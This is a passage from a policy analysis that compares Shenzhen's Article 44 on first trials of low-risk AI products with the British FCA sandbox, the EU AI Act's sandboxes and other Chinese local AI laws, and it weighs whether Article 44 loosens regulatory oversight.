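2. Staff screen the application within two to three weeks. A panel of senior officials then takes 8 to 12 weeks to decide.
3. A case officer helps the company prepare the test. A company that needs a licence applies for a restricted one, which covers only the agreed test.
4. The company tests the product on the market, normally for about six months.
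5. The company leaves the sandbox and submits a final report within three months. If the test succeeded, it can ask the FCA to lift the restrictions on its licence.

Each test also has safeguards to limit harm. The FCA's *Default standards for sandbox testing parameters* provides for "a strict limit to the size of the test". Other safeguards depend on the product. In the first two rounds, they included holding extra capital and having a qualified adviser check automated financial advice, according to the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report*.

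In return, the company may get relief from some rules. According to the FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox*, the regulator can waive or modify its own rules for a test, but it can't waive national or international law. It can also issue a letter promising not to take enforcement action over the test. The letter expires when the test ends and doesn't limit what the company may owe its customers.

About 90% of the companies that finished testing in the first round of the FCA's sandbox moved towards a wider launch. This is weak evidence that sandboxes work, because the FCA accepted about a third of applicants and would have chosen promising ones. The figure also measures commercial progress, not whether customers were safer.

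### The EU's version for AI

The EU's AI Act applies the same model to AI. Article 57 requires every member state to have at least one national AI sandbox. The original deadline was 2 August 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a commentary by the law firm CMS. An amending law, also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the deadline to 2 August 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*.

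New provisions on real-world testing and access to sandboxes applied sooner, from 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*. The amended Article 57 also allows the AI Office, the European Commission's AI body, to open a sandbox for the whole EU.

The amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes* requires the company and the national authority to agree on a plan before the test. The authority supervises the test and can suspend it if the company cannot adequately reduce a significant risk. A company that harms somebody remains liable, but it will not face fines under the AI Act if it keeps to the plan and follows official guidance in good faith.

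The authority then writes an exit report on the test and its results. Those who later check whether the product complies with the Act must take the report "positively into account", which can speed up approval. National authorities must also write annual reports on their sandboxes, covering incidents as well as successes, and publish the reports or summaries of them.

| Feature | British sandbox | EU AI sandbox | Article 44 |
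|---|---|---|---|
| Application and selection | Company applies, and a panel decides | National authority admits companies | No procedure |
| Test plan | Agreed with the FCA | Agreed with the authority | Not required |
| Limits | About six months and few customers | Limited time, before general sale | Limits on the type of product and area of use, but not on time or size |
| Supervision | Case officer | Authority, which can suspend the test | Ordinary supervision |
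| Relief from rules | Waivers of FCA rules, no-enforcement letters | No AI Act fines if the company follows the plan and guidance | None stated |
| Exit | Final report, then a possible full licence | Exit report that can speed up approval | No procedure |

Like a sandbox, Article 44 is meant to let companies try new products before the rules for them are settled. But it accepts only low-risk products, while sandboxes are most useful for heavily regulated ones. The hypothetical office transcription device would probably not get into a sandbox like Britain's, even if it covered office software, because the device's maker doesn't need the help.

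### Sandboxes and first trials elsewhere in China

China's central bank, the People's Bank of China, was already running a scheme closer to a sandbox than Article 44 is. It began trials of financial technology in Beijing in December 2019 and extended them to Shenzhen and other cities in 2020. It publishes a description of each project for public comment before the trial begins. Shenzhen's rules on driverless vehicles, which involve applications, temporary plates and insurance, are also closer to a sandbox.

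Shanghai's AI regulation, which took effect on 1 October 2022, a month before Shenzhen's, explicitly uses the term "sandbox supervision" (沙盒监管). In Article 65, the Shanghai Municipal People's Congress directs the city government to explore it along with graded governance. High-risk products go on a list and undergo a compliance review. Companies with medium- or low-risk products must disclose information beforehand, and the authorities exercise control afterwards, an approach meant to promote first trials.

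Shanghai's clause on first trials is broader than Shenzhen's. It includes medium-risk products, sets no condition about standards and excludes no areas. It is also less definite, since it directs the government to "promote" first trials, whereas Shenzhen's Article 44 allows them. Shanghai left the details to a separate measure, as Shenzhen did with its grading rules. Shanghai's duty to "explore" sandboxes doesn't oblige the city to open one.

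Shanghai relaxed enforcement more openly than Shenzhen. Shanghai's Article 65 allows city departments to list minor violations that they will not punish and to use criticism and guidance instead. Shenzhen's Article 44 has no such provision. The English translation in AGORA's *Regulations for the Promotion of the Development of the AI Industry* (2022) obscures Shanghai's leniency by calling the list "a list of non-administrative penalties".

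Many more places began writing AI laws in 2026. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, told 张 and colleagues that the 2022 laws were written before the public had heard of large AI models and focused on getting the industry started. The new drafts still promote the industry but have firmer safety rules. Guangzhou's draft, for example, would ban the use of AI in driving or medical support without an effective way to intervene (曹 and 郭, 2026, *广州拟为人工智能立法*).

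| Place | Status | First trials of products | Sandbox | Graded supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen | In force since 1 November 2022 | Yes, for low-risk products | No | Yes |
| Shanghai | In force since 1 October 2022 | Yes, for medium- and low-risk products | City to explore | Yes |
| Suzhou | In force since 1 December 2026 | Not reported | Not reported | Probably |
| Guangzhou | Revised draft, awaiting third reading in mid-October 2026 | Not reported | Not reported | Yes |
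| Xiamen | Draft, first reading on 26 August 2026 | Not reported | Not reported | Yes |
| Guangdong | Draft, not yet before the legislature in mid-October 2026 | Not reported | Not reported | Probably |

The entries for the four newer laws are based on press summaries, which could easily omit a clause on trials. TMTPost's *江苏首部人工智能专项地方性法规在苏州出台* (2026) reports that Suzhou's law covers computing power, data, support for companies and the use of AI in industry and public services. Guangdong was still asking for comments on its draft on 13 September, according to 南方网's *构建人工智能发展制度框架* (2026). 张 and colleagues describe graded supervision as a common feature of the new local laws, so Suzhou and Guangdong have probably adopted it too.

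Xiamen is also a special economic zone. According to 蔡 (2026), in *厦门人工智能产业促进条例草案提交一审*, Zheng Xuwei, an official of its legislature, said that the AI law uses the zone's advantage in first trials. Zheng was referring to Xiamen's freedom to experiment with legislation, not to trials of individual products.

Guangzhou's draft addresses some of the problems with Article 44, though it doesn't mention first trials. The city would have to publish a list of AI scenarios every year, giving the conditions for using each one, the application procedure, the organisation responsible and the time limit.

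Nanjing and Hangzhou have gone further towards a sandbox. Their drafts allow limited pilots of new technologies whose risks are still uncertain, which 张 and colleagues describe as writing local "sandbox supervision" into law. Shenzhen's approach is nearly the opposite, because Article 44 requires a product to be low-risk before its trial starts. This limits what officials can learn, since they learn most from a trial when they do not yet know how risky the product is.

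### Arguments that Article 44 loosens oversight

Few analysts have written about Article 44 itself. Bird & Bird expected other cities to follow Shenzhen's example but did not discuss the effect on oversight. Chinese scholars have written more about national legislation and the EU's sandboxes. Most arguments on both sides are therefore inferences from the regulation's text, and no named analyst is known to have made them about Article 44.

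The regulation doesn't define "low-risk", so a company could give its own product that label and begin a trial. This doesn't weaken oversight under Article 44, because the label brings no relief from other rules. The label matters more under Article 66, because a company that wrongly called its product low-risk could skip the advance assessment for high-risk applications. That gap would exist even without Article 44, and writing the missing grading rules would close it.

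There is also a case for keeping risk categories flexible. Dong Yulan, who heads AI development at Hangzhou's development and reform commission, told 张 and colleagues that AI changes quickly, and that adjusting supervision to the setting and the risk protects safety while leaving room to refine the risk lists later. Dong was defending the newer drafts, not Article 44, and the argument works less well for Shenzhen, which has no known grading rules to refine.

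A second concern is that Article 44 doesn't make anyone responsible for deciding which products may enter trial use. Xu Wei and Zhang Limei (2024), in *人工智能立法*, list unclear regulatory responsibility among five problems with China's AI legislation in general, and Article 44 is a good example of that problem. Zhang Guangwei (2024), in *欧盟人工智能监管沙盒制度的功能、局限及其启示*, recommends that Chinese AI sandboxes have clear responsibilities and better exit rules, but Article 44 has neither.

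The reply is that a sandbox needs a gatekeeper mainly because it grants exemptions, and Article 44 grants none. If a trial breaks the law, the relevant regulator can act under its ordinary powers. A formal scheme could also be more trouble than it is worth for low-risk products. The European Parliament's research service (EPRS 2026) cites a World Bank warning that paperwork and a lack of resources could outweigh a sandbox's benefits. However, a regulator cannot act on a trial it does not know about. A simple duty to register each trial would solve much of this problem with little effort.

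Critics could also object to the reliance on international standards, because a foreign body may have written them without Chinese users in mind. For example, speech software could meet an international standard for Mandarin and still fail Cantonese speakers. A company might also choose the easiest standard, because nobody has to check its choice.

Requiring products to meet an international standard doesn't loosen oversight, because companies generally don't have to meet one to sell a product. The rule's weakness is that it lacks an independent check. Article 37 of Shanghai's regulation shows one way to provide it. Companies and industry associations can use a "Shanghai Standard" mark on AI standards that a third party judges to be leading in China and advanced internationally. The mark is voluntary and applies to the standard, so somebody would still have to test whether the product met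 it.

The bureau both promotes the industry and helps supervise it, which is a more serious concern. An official who wants the industry to grow may be slow to stop a promising trial. Shanghai's regulation also puts an industry department in charge of AI development, but unlike Shenzhen's, it doesn't give that department the daily work of the city's ethics committee.

Article 6 of the regulation leaves Shenzhen's police, health department, market regulator and internet regulator with their own responsibilities, so they can still act, and the bureau can't protect a company from all of them. This is a safeguard when a product breaks a specific rule that one of them enforces. It helps less when a product causes a new kind of harm that no department clearly covers, which matters because Article 44 is for new products.

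### Arguments that oversight remains in place

The strongest evidence that Article 44 loosens oversight only slightly is its wording, which excludes the areas where trials could do the most damage. But the exclusion does not ban trials in those areas, as the city's scenario lists show, and people in those trials have to rely on other laws for protection.

The regulation's other duties also apply during a trial, but the company assesses its product's possible harms without outside review. In the British sandbox, the FCA and the company agree on safeguards before any customer takes part.

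National AI rules are a firmer protection, because the company does not decide whether it has met them. 张 and colleagues list requirements that China has introduced in recent years, including safety assessments of AI models, ethics reviews, the filing of algorithms with the authorities and labels on AI-generated content. Article 44 waives none of them, so a company running a first trial must meet whichever apply to its product.

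Many trials would fall outside some of the rules, however. For instance, China's interim measures on generative AI cover services offered to the public in China, so a company that tested a chatbot only on its own staff would not have to follow them. This gap is reasonable for small internal tests, and Article 44 did not create it.

Supporters can also argue that trials improve oversight in the long run by providing evidence for standards. Koty (2021), a China Briefing analyst writing when the regulation was still a draft, suggested that Shenzhen's rules could influence national AI standards. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China*, describe local experiments that led to national standards for self-driving vehicles and financial AI. Officials are much more closely involved in both fields than Article 44 requires.

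Companies have no duty to report on first trials and so have little reason to publish a failure, which means the evidence might never reach the people who write standards. Article 67 of the regulation requires the city's science and technology department to run "social experiments" on AI and collect data on its effects on jobs, behaviour and fairness, but it doesn't connect this work with first trials. The city could make the connection without amending Article 44 by using the grading rules under Article 66 to require companies to register each trial and report what happened.
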